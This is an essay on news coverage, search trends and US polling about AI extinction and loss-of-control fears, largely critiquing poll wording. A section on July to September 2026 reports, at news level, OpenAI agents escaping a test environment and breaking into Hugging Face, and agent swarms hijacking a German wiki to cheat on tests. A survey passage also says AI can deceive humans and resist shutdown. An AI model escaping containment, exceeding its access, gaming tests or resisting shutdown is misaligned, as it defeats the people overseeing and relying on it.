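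The evidence for that increase is limited, even though the archive is large. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if any one of the three workers marked it. They tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed it. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the real cases. If the workers were equally accurate about losing control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. That would distort the trend only if mistakes were more common in some years than in others.

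Newspaper articles are also not a direct measure of public opinion, despite the study's title. To check whether the trend extended beyond the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The share about losing control rose there too. But Reddit users read the news and reporters read Reddit, so the similar trends don't show which came first.

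The sharp rise in coverage followed a front-page story in 2009 about computer scientists who met at Asilomar, California, to discuss whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting. At least some of the worry seems to have reached the newspaper from experts, not because readers asked for it.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 greatly increased AI news, including in outlets that had barely covered the subject. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined this change using frame semantics, which sorts sentences by the kind of situation their words describe. It found that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist, and that more mentions of AI came in sentences that quoted somebody or reported a comment. This method can show that the language changed when ChatGPT appeared,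 but not that ChatGPT caused the change.

Coverage had not grown steadily more worried before then. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of debate articles in Swedish newspapers, reviews earlier research in which 47% of articles about AI explicitly mentioned risks, with fewer mentions by 2020 and 2021. It also describes a study of English-language news about generative AI, in which coverage spiked around major breakthroughs and policy debates. That pattern suggests events determine much of the timing of coverage, regardless of what readers want.

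The largest of these content analyses, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised every harm the articles mentioned and put each into one of seven categories. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. Its average accuracy score was 0.90 out of 1 on 300 harms that the researchers had also sorted by hand.

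| Category of harm | Share of US articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental damage | 37.3% |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Unsafe, faulty or limited AI systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The category of unsafe, faulty or limited systems includes extinction, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to get around. So fewer than a fifth of these American articles can have been about AI destroying humanity, and probably far fewer. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm and extinction. They also differed on malicious use, which could mean the government making AI "woke" in right-leaning outlets and extremists using AI to spread propaganda in left-leaning ones. Two readers who tell a pollster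 they worry about AI misuse might therefore have very different culprits in mind.

The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, mostly because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Readers of subscription newspapers may therefore have seen a different mix of coverage.

If coverage sets the public's agenda, people should think of jobs and misuse before they think of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found roughly this pattern when messages about jobs outperformed messages about existential risk. But people would presumably worry about losing their jobs even without news coverage.

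### What people searched for

Search records come closer to showing what an audience wants to know. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked searches from August 2021 to September 2025 with Google Trends, which reports how popular a search is relative to others. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction signed by the heads of leading AI companies. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose when three deaths linked to chatbots were in the news, a Belgian man's in April 2023 and two American teenagers' in October 2024 and August 2025. The last rise was by far the largest, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose with it.

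Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that warnings of extinction had failed to interest people in regulation, while a story about one child had succeeded. The graphs only partly support this. Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so it doesn't show how many people searched. If searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025 were 50 times as common as searches for "AI regulation" had ever been, the regulation line on a shared chart would never have risen above 2 before then, even if it represented many thousands of people. Charted alone, "AI extinction" shows growing, though uneven, interest from a very low base.

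Search results also depend on the phrase chosen. A campaigner or journalist might write "AI extinction", while a frightened person might type something else. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" could have more than one cause. Parents may have wanted new rules after hearing about a death, but American attorneys general were also writing to AI companies about the dangers to children, and some people may have been looking up that story. The researchers describe searches as volatile and a poor guide to whether people will stay involved.

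### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

Search data also provide evidence about the claim, which Hoes and Gilardi tested by experiment, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. An analysis posted online in late 2023 compared Google searches for 14 topics before, during and after that spring's burst of attention to extinction. The topics included algorithmic bias, copyright, and researchers and organisations known for their work on present harms. Searches for 11 of the 14 were higher afterwards than in the months before.

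Such a rise could simply reflect growing interest in AI overall. The analysis therefore estimated how interest in each topic moved with interest in extinction, after allowing for general interest in AI. For 10 of the 14 topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and in the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of extinction warnings, rose with interest in extinction. Interest in copyright and in AI ethics fell as interest in extinction rose, by 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations respectively.

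Most other records from 2023 were consistent with this. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August, its largest grant to the group so far. President Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. The Bletchley summit was the exception because three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Its British organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

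These results are inconclusive. The model assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both sets of searches, but one almost certainly did. For example, a reporter covering the extinction statement would naturally ask a critic for comment, and readers would then search for the critic's name. Those searches would look like evidence that attention to extinction risk increased interest in present harms, although the readers may only have wanted to know who the critic was. The search term "copyright" also covers far more than AI. The data stop after a few months, which is too soon to see whether foundations or governments changed their priorities.

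### July to September 2026

For most of this period, journalists writing about loss of control had only forecasts and laboratory tests to report, but in the summer of 2026 they had incidents. In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts this breach and a story Reuters published on the weekend of 5 and 6 September about a swarm of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website that anyone could edit and used it to cheat in tests.

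Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic a few days later. In posts on X on 8 or 9 September, depending on the time zone, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but the public agreement of important staff still at Anthropic was new, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

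One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That post had more than 10 million views, according to a BBC figure in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reported that Alexander Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also backed Coxon. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai, another DeepMind safety researcher, had also quit with a warning by 16 September.

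Meanwhile, some leading researchers and executives were pressing for slower development, as the Greek outlet Newsbeast reported in *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and some may have first heard of the calls from the question itself. The figure still suggests that the story had reached well beyond people who already cared about AI safety. On 28 September, after the poll closed, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because of the results of internal safety tests.

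Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reported that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September compared with August. A 5,000% rise means 51 times as many searches, but that could still involve few people if the starting number was small. For example, if 20 people a day had typed the phrase in August, the same rise would bring the number to 1,020 a day in September.

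### Whether people now had something to remember

Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that an AI takeover feels unreal because nobody has experienced anything like it. The events of 2026 partly changed that, because people can now think of a case in which an AI escaped its makers' control. The availability heuristic suggests that this should make further cases seem more likely.

But the breaches happened to companies and a website, and hardly anyone felt the effects, whereas the chatbot suicides had named victims and grieving parents. An escape from a test is also only a temporary loss of control, far short of extinction. Rough search figures suggest that insiders saying they were afraid led more people to search "will AI kill us all?" than the July breach did. That search was 51 times as common in September as in August, so it must have been rare in the month after the breach. People curious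 about the breach, however, would have searched for something else.

The incidents may not change the minds of people who already have a view. *Why They Disagree* analysed 209 conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast reached about existential risk, and found that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argued that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argued that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Someone who agrees with LeCun could see the July breach as a failure that engineers found and can learn from, and someone who agrees with Yampolskiy could see it as showing that containment fails and will one day fail with a more dangerous system.

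### Drama, uncertainty and powerlessness in the stories

The September stories reported uncertain claims, but their headlines used the most dramatic parts. LBC's headline said a researcher had warned that AI could wipe out the human race "by the end of the decade", whereas Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could. International Business Times put Hubinger's "over 10%" in its headline but left his follow-up post for the body of the article. In that post, he said that today's models pose a low risk and that his worry is superintelligence. Anthropic's own August assessment was even harder to fit into a headline, because the company rated the risk low but said it was less confident of this than before.

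The International Business Times article did explain these qualifications, but someone who saw only the headline would see the number without them. Scepticism can be just as blunt. The standfirst of *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article by the science writer Philip Ball in *Prospect*, calls extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, was more cautious. She told the BBC that some of the messaging could be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock-market listings.

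The coverage also conveyed powerlessness, sometimes as a joke. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* argued that people already live with nuclear weapons and climate change, so AI "just needs to get in line". The Reuters article about the poll reported calls for the US government to act and explained that little was likely to happen soon because the House of Representatives was in recess until November. The report was accurate, but it gave readers a serious threat and no effective response, a combination that Witte expected to make people manage their fear instead of the danger.

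Some readers may have responded to news about AI by looking up survival skills. Independent en Español reported that searches for "what you need to survive" rose by 1,026% in a month, and that searches for water purification tablets, foraging guides and how to make stone tools rose by more than 500%. The historian Hannah Platts suggested that traditional skills can give people some sense of control when technology is changing quickly. This is plausible, but the search analysis came from the makers of Nibble, a learning app for which Platts works as an expert, and the company has an interest in the idea that people want to learn practical things. No evidence links the people who made these searches with the people searching for AI.

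Posts by worried people also suggest that control is central to their fear. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from 2023 to 2025 on two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Language models sorted the posts by subject, and another program scored their emotions. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risks, while the most common subject was people's struggle to regulate their own use. People who join such forums are not typical of the public, though.

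Journalists seem to give this aspect of AI less space. In Allaham and colleagues' analysis, the category that includes losing human agency to machines was the least common of the seven, appearing in 9.3% of articles. Even that category is about people relying too much on AI, rather than citizens feeling they have no say over it. None of these content analyses recorded whether a story told readers anything they could do. Adding that would be easy and would show whether warnings in AI news usually come with a remedy.

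### What time series can show about cause

A time series is a set of measurements of the same thing at successive times, such as the number of AI stories each week. With one series for coverage and another for concern, a researcher could test the first half of the loop with an equation like this:

concern this week = a × concern last week + b × coverage last week + other influences

If b is clearly above zero, last week's coverage helps to predict this week's concern, even after allowing for existing concern. Economists call this Granger causality. Swapping the two series tests whether higher concern predicts more coverage a week later.

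The name is misleading, because one thing can predict another without causing it. Suppose a company discloses a breach on Monday, newspapers report it on Tuesday and most people search for it on Wednesday. Coverage would predict searches, but people might have learned of the breach from social media and searched just as much without the coverage. Coxon's posts were public on X, so some of September's searches may have had nothing to do with news coverage.

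The effects of individual events are especially hard to separate in September 2026. The Reuters story about the German website, the claims by Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman that AGI had arrived, and the resignations all came within a few weeks, too close together for a monthly poll to distinguish their effects. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% in August to 39%, but a rise that small could be chance.

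Researchers can better isolate the effect of news coverage when something unrelated to the subject changes how much coverage it gets. In 2007 Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed that the United States was less likely to send relief after a foreign disaster if it happened during the Olympic Games, when the news had less room for it. The Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, so the difference suggests that coverage influenced relief decisions. The same approach might work for AI incidents, by comparing those that became public on busy news days with those that did so on quiet ones, but it would need many more incidents than there have been so far.

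An experiment would be better still. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects at times the researchers picked at random. In 2017 they reported that people then posted more about those subjects on social media. Researchers could repeat this experiment with AI safety as one of the subjects, then survey readers some weeks later to see whether the extra attention had made them more worried about it or led them to give it higher priority.

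Testing the editors' part of the loop would require newsrooms to cooperate. A publisher could hide the readership figures for AI stories from a random half of its editors for a few months, then count how many new AI stories each group commissioned. If editors who could see the figures commissioned more of whatever was popular, the two counts would diverge.

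## National polls and the effect of question wording

News organisations pay for many polls about AI and usually lead with one number. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned AI might threaten human survival. The next month, 33% told ABC News and its partners that AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Public opinion need not have changed between the two polls, because the pollsters asked different questions and counted different answers.

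### From 2015 to September 2026

Pollsters have rarely repeated the same question about AI over many years, according to Our World in Data, so it is hard to say whether concern is growing. Monmouth University asked Americans in April 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Chance could produce a gap of about seven or eight points between two samples of this size, so the rise was probably real.

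Over the same period, Americans did not become more pessimistic about AI in general. In 2015, 42% expected it to do society more harm than good, and in 2023, 41% did. Another firm had found 39% in 1987, though 20% then expected more good than harm, compared with 9% in 2023. The increase in worry about extinction was not confined to people who followed the subject, since in 2023 people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

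Concern then seems to have levelled off. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race in April 2023, and 43% in June 2025. Pew's more general measure, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 but was 50% in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore had a reasonable case when they wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern. The main evidence against them was a YouGov poll for Yahoo that autumn, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to Android Central. YouGov had found 44% in 2023, but with a differently worded question.

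In 2026 the results began to diverge. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans had become less favorable towards AI after two years of becoming more favorable, and that the change was greatest among young adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also found that young people's concern was still rising. Yet TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* reported that Pew's national figure in June was the same as in 2023.

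The largest change in concern about extinction was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that their concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, this increase alone would raise the national figure by about five points.

Even that summer's events did not affect every measure. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People can become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their minds about everyday AI. So Trippenbach and colleagues' statement is now out of date for liberals and probably for young adults, but it still describes several national averages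 fairly well.

### One poll, several headlines

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults for Politico how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Another 15% chose a very small risk, 7% no risk and 15% didn't know, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. An editor could have written any of these invented headlines without misreporting a figure:

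| Headline | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most Americans think AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant, moderate | 63% |
| Three in four Americans with an opinion see a danger | The same, leaving out "don't know" | 74% |
| Over a third see a serious risk | Almost certain, significant | 37% |
| One in six is almost certain AI will destroy us | Almost certain | 17% |
| Most Americans don't call the risk significant | Moderate, very small, none, "don't know" | 63% |

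The top and bottom rows have the same percentage because both include the 26% who chose "moderate". They may have had a 30% chance in mind, or may have picked the middle of the scale because they had never thought about the question. Readers can't tell which, so a headline that counts these people as believing in the danger relies on a generous guess.

Headlines about this poll reported fear, although the risk question didn't ask how people felt. Examples include Landymore's (2026) *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Someone could rate the risk as "moderate" without being afraid of it.

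Quinnipiac's 73% also combines the 38% of respondents who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Most of the ten-point gap between this figure and Politico's 63% comes from how the pollsters handled uncertainty. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, probably because interviewers didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, whereas 15% of Politico's chose it. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll and 74% saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll, though the exact match is partly luck because the questions were different.

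The polls differ less in the share of people who gave the strongest answers than in their headline totals. In September, 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty (Politico) and 38% were very concerned (Quinnipiac). In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a poll published in October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. This is some evidence that about a third of Americans took the danger very seriously that autumn, although "very concerned" describes a feeling and "high risk" a judgement.

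### Rating one danger and choosing between several

People can express concern about any number of dangers when a pollster names them one at a time. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, people instead picked up to three causes they thought most likely.

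| Cause of extinction | Concerned about it, April 2023 | Among the three likeliest, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Every figure is lower in the second column, because people had only three choices and were judging likelihood instead of concern. But the figure for AI fell by about two-thirds, and the figure for nuclear war by less than a fifth. The time between the surveys can't explain most of the drop for AI, since concern about it was still 43% two months before the second survey. Many people who say they are concerned about AI evidently think other things are more likely to kill everyone.

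AI came fifth on both lists. It placed lower on an even stricter question in 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause. An estimated 4% would choose AI and 42% nuclear war.

The order also changes when people compare AI's dangers with one another. In ABC's October poll, which asked about several risks, the fewest people rated extinction a high risk. In comparison, 73% gave that rating to AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% to job losses, and 62% to people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.

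AI ranks even lower when people weigh it against every other political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and listed AI.

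Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27) made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everybody else (4 out of 73). The percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity had little to do with naming it as a political priority. The headline's "don't care" is still too strong, because a voter with two choices might pick the cost of living and health care while caring a good deal about AI.

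Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Other polls partly fit this explanation. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. In ABC's poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so those who expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves may not be picturing extinction very concretely.

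Jain's poll also came before the incidents of July to September. Repeating its two questions now would show whether those events moved AI up the list, and would test Jain's explanation better than any increase in prompted worry could.

### Agreement, guesses and undefined terms

Some respondents agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 asked whether AI threatened humanity's future, and 61% agreed while 22% disagreed, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*. Giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI doesn't threaten humanity, and comparing the results would have helped measure the effect of acquiescence.

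People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. These people weren't necessarily confused, since AI may well do both, but a campaigner could quote only the result that suited them.

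Campaign groups sometimes use wording that makes agreement even easier. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of those surveyed, 63% said yes and 17% said no. Naming weapons of mass destruction reminds people of reasons to say yes, and the question includes no reason to say no. It covers only what *could* happen, and it concerns people misusing AI at least as much as AI escaping control.

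Two other questions also happened to produce a figure of 63%. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, and in the Yahoo poll, 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. The three questions concerned misuse, extinction and loss of control, so a reader who took the matching figures as confirmation of a single result would be mistaken.

Some poll respondents form an opinion only when asked. In a study from around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Questions about the distant future of AI may get similar answers, even though AI itself exists. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 31% said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" and another 9% "not at all". These respondents can answer a question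 about extinction sincerely and give a different answer the next day.

Vague terms make this worse. Monmouth told people that AI meant computers able to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. In 2015, 30% had never heard the term, but by 2026 most Americans had a particular product in mind when they heard it. Answers to a question about "AI" could therefore have changed even if each respondent's attitude to superintelligence had stayed the same, because the word had come to mean something different to them.

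Future of Life Institute (2025), from an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, avoids this problem by asking about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, but its survey has other weaknesses. It reports that people who know more about AI are more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop such systems. However, part of the knowledge test was whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe alarming facts about AI will tend to be more alarmed, whether or not they know much else about it. Half of Americans also thought that advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that itself makes harm sound likely.

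Fewer people expressed concern when YouGov asked about technology in general instead of AI. In March 2026, 41% were concerned that *a technology* would end the human race, compared with 43% and 46% in earlier YouGov polls about AI. AI is a technology, so the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern. The gap is small and the polls took place at different times, but YouGov had found the same pattern within one survey in 2023, when 43% were concerned about human extinction with no cause named and 66% about extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event likelier than a more general one that includes it. The availability heuristic would also explain it, because a named cause gives people something to imagine.

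### What YouGov learned by changing its own question

YouGov's first poll on human extinction from AI, in April 2023, asked 20,810 adults how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether they supported a pause in AI development. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The poll asked about extinction only after these questions, and critics reasonably suspected that they had frightened people.

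Later that month YouGov ran another poll, of 1,000 people. This time it asked about the pause last, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Again 46% were concerned about extinction by AI, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% before. Either question order did not create the concern, or the list of other catastrophes frightened people about as much as the earlier questions had.

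YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of the pause question. A plain version got 57% support. A version mentioning the technology leaders who had called for a pause got 61%, and a version that added their critics' arguments got 60%. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. With only about 333 people per version, though, chance alone could produce gaps of seven points, so a real effect of that size could have gone unnoticed.

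For some groups, the kind of sample may matter more than the wording. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, while YouGov selects from people who have signed up to take surveys and weights their answers to match the population. People on opt-in panels sometimes answer carelessly. Pew reported in 2024 that 12% of the under-30s in one opt-in survey claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

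This may help to explain why polls disagree about age. In Monmouth's telephone poll of January 2023, Americans aged 55 and over were more worried about extinction than those under 35 (61% against 46%). In YouGov's online poll that April, adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 65 and over (60% against 30%). The launch of a more powerful chatbot between the two polls is very unlikely to have reversed the pattern so quickly. Young people in YouGov's poll were also more concerned about alien invasion by a similar margin, which suggests careless or playful answers. But they were no more concerned than older people about nuclear weapons or world war, so such answers can't fully explain the difference. By 2026, polls with random samples had also found young people more negative about AI. In one of them, by ABC, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged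 40 and over.

### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans appeared more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, but the gap had reversed by 2026. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
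| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destruction | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| ABC, October 2026 | High risk of extinction | 40% | 24% |

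Political leaders may have caused some of this reversal. ABC notes that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and people often adopt positions from politicians they already support. But Republicans' concern hardly changed in YouGov's data, and it should have fallen if they had followed Trump. Liberals' concern rose, perhaps because they reacted against Trump or became warier of AI once a president they distrust was in charge of it. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and each fits a reversal that coincided with a change of president.

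The size of the partisan gap depends on which answers are counted. In a Politico poll, 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters thought destruction almost certain, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Nearly all the difference was among those who called the risk "significant" (26% against 17%). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a much wider split, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

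Democrats and Republicans can give almost identical answers when a question doesn't involve strong language or the speed of development. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found in July 2026 that 84% to 87% of each party saw AI as a risk to society. Clearer Thinking compared 16 worries about AI and found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to want this. They disagreed much more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries. Partisan arguments over AI may therefore be more about what to give up for safety than about whether people want it.

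### Support for slowing down

American polls with quite different questions agree that far more people want AI development to slow down than to speed up.

| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Supporting or opposing a six-month pause, in three wordings | 57–61% support, 19–22% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing because AI is "good enough", or continuing for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
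| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether development is too quick, about right or too slow | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for what US companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Each poll found a majority for slowing down, but the size of the majority varied. Politico's poll reminded people of AI's benefits and found the smallest lead for slowing down. It also asked about a pause, which is a stronger measure than the slowdown Reuters asked about.

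The meaning of "stop" also varies between polls. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most of that difference probably comes from the condition in Quinnipiac's option, because a temporary halt for safety tests is a smaller demand than giving up AI.

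Competition with China complicates these answers. CBS found that most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, although more people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times. But almost nobody opposes the phrase "safely and responsibly", and these answers don't show how many people would still choose safety if it meant China would build a more powerful AI first.

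Polls with different methods have found that more people fear what humans will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS's respondents also worried more about human misuse. This was after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests. Part of the concern people express when asked about AI and human survival may therefore have little to do with an AGI pursuing its own goals.

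### Powerlessness, distrust and demands for rules

Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. According to a summary of the results in New Space Economy (2025), 57% felt they had little or no control and 13% felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share wanting more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%.

In a later Pew survey, from June 2026, 53% of US adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their health care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. White adults felt this way more often (60%) than Black (43%), Asian (42%) or Hispanic adults (40%). White Americans don't generally have less influence over institutions than these groups, so the question may partly measure how much control people expect to have. Nearly half of respondents were unsure whether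 AI had been used in their care.

This is not quite the same as feeling unable to prevent a catastrophe. A patient can ask a doctor not to use AI for a diagnosis but has no such say over whether a laboratory builds a superintelligence. Still, this is better evidence of how people feel about AI than the general questionnaires on locus of control.

Trust in the leaders of AI companies is also low. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Still, roughly half of Politico's respondents thought that executives who warn about extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

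People trust governments only slightly more. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported similar doubts across age groups and education levels in spring 2026.

Compensatory control theory predicts that people who feel powerless will trust the authorities, and Witte's model predicts that they will avoid the subject or deny the danger. The polls don't seem to fit either prediction well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. At least 60% of respondents must therefore have held both views (74 + 86 − 100), which is at least four in five of those who distrusted the leaders.

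Distrust usually goes with demands for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found this demand across the political spectrum, with majorities saying the government had done too little about AI. CBS found that concern about lost jobs was especially strong among people who wanted the government to restrict AI.

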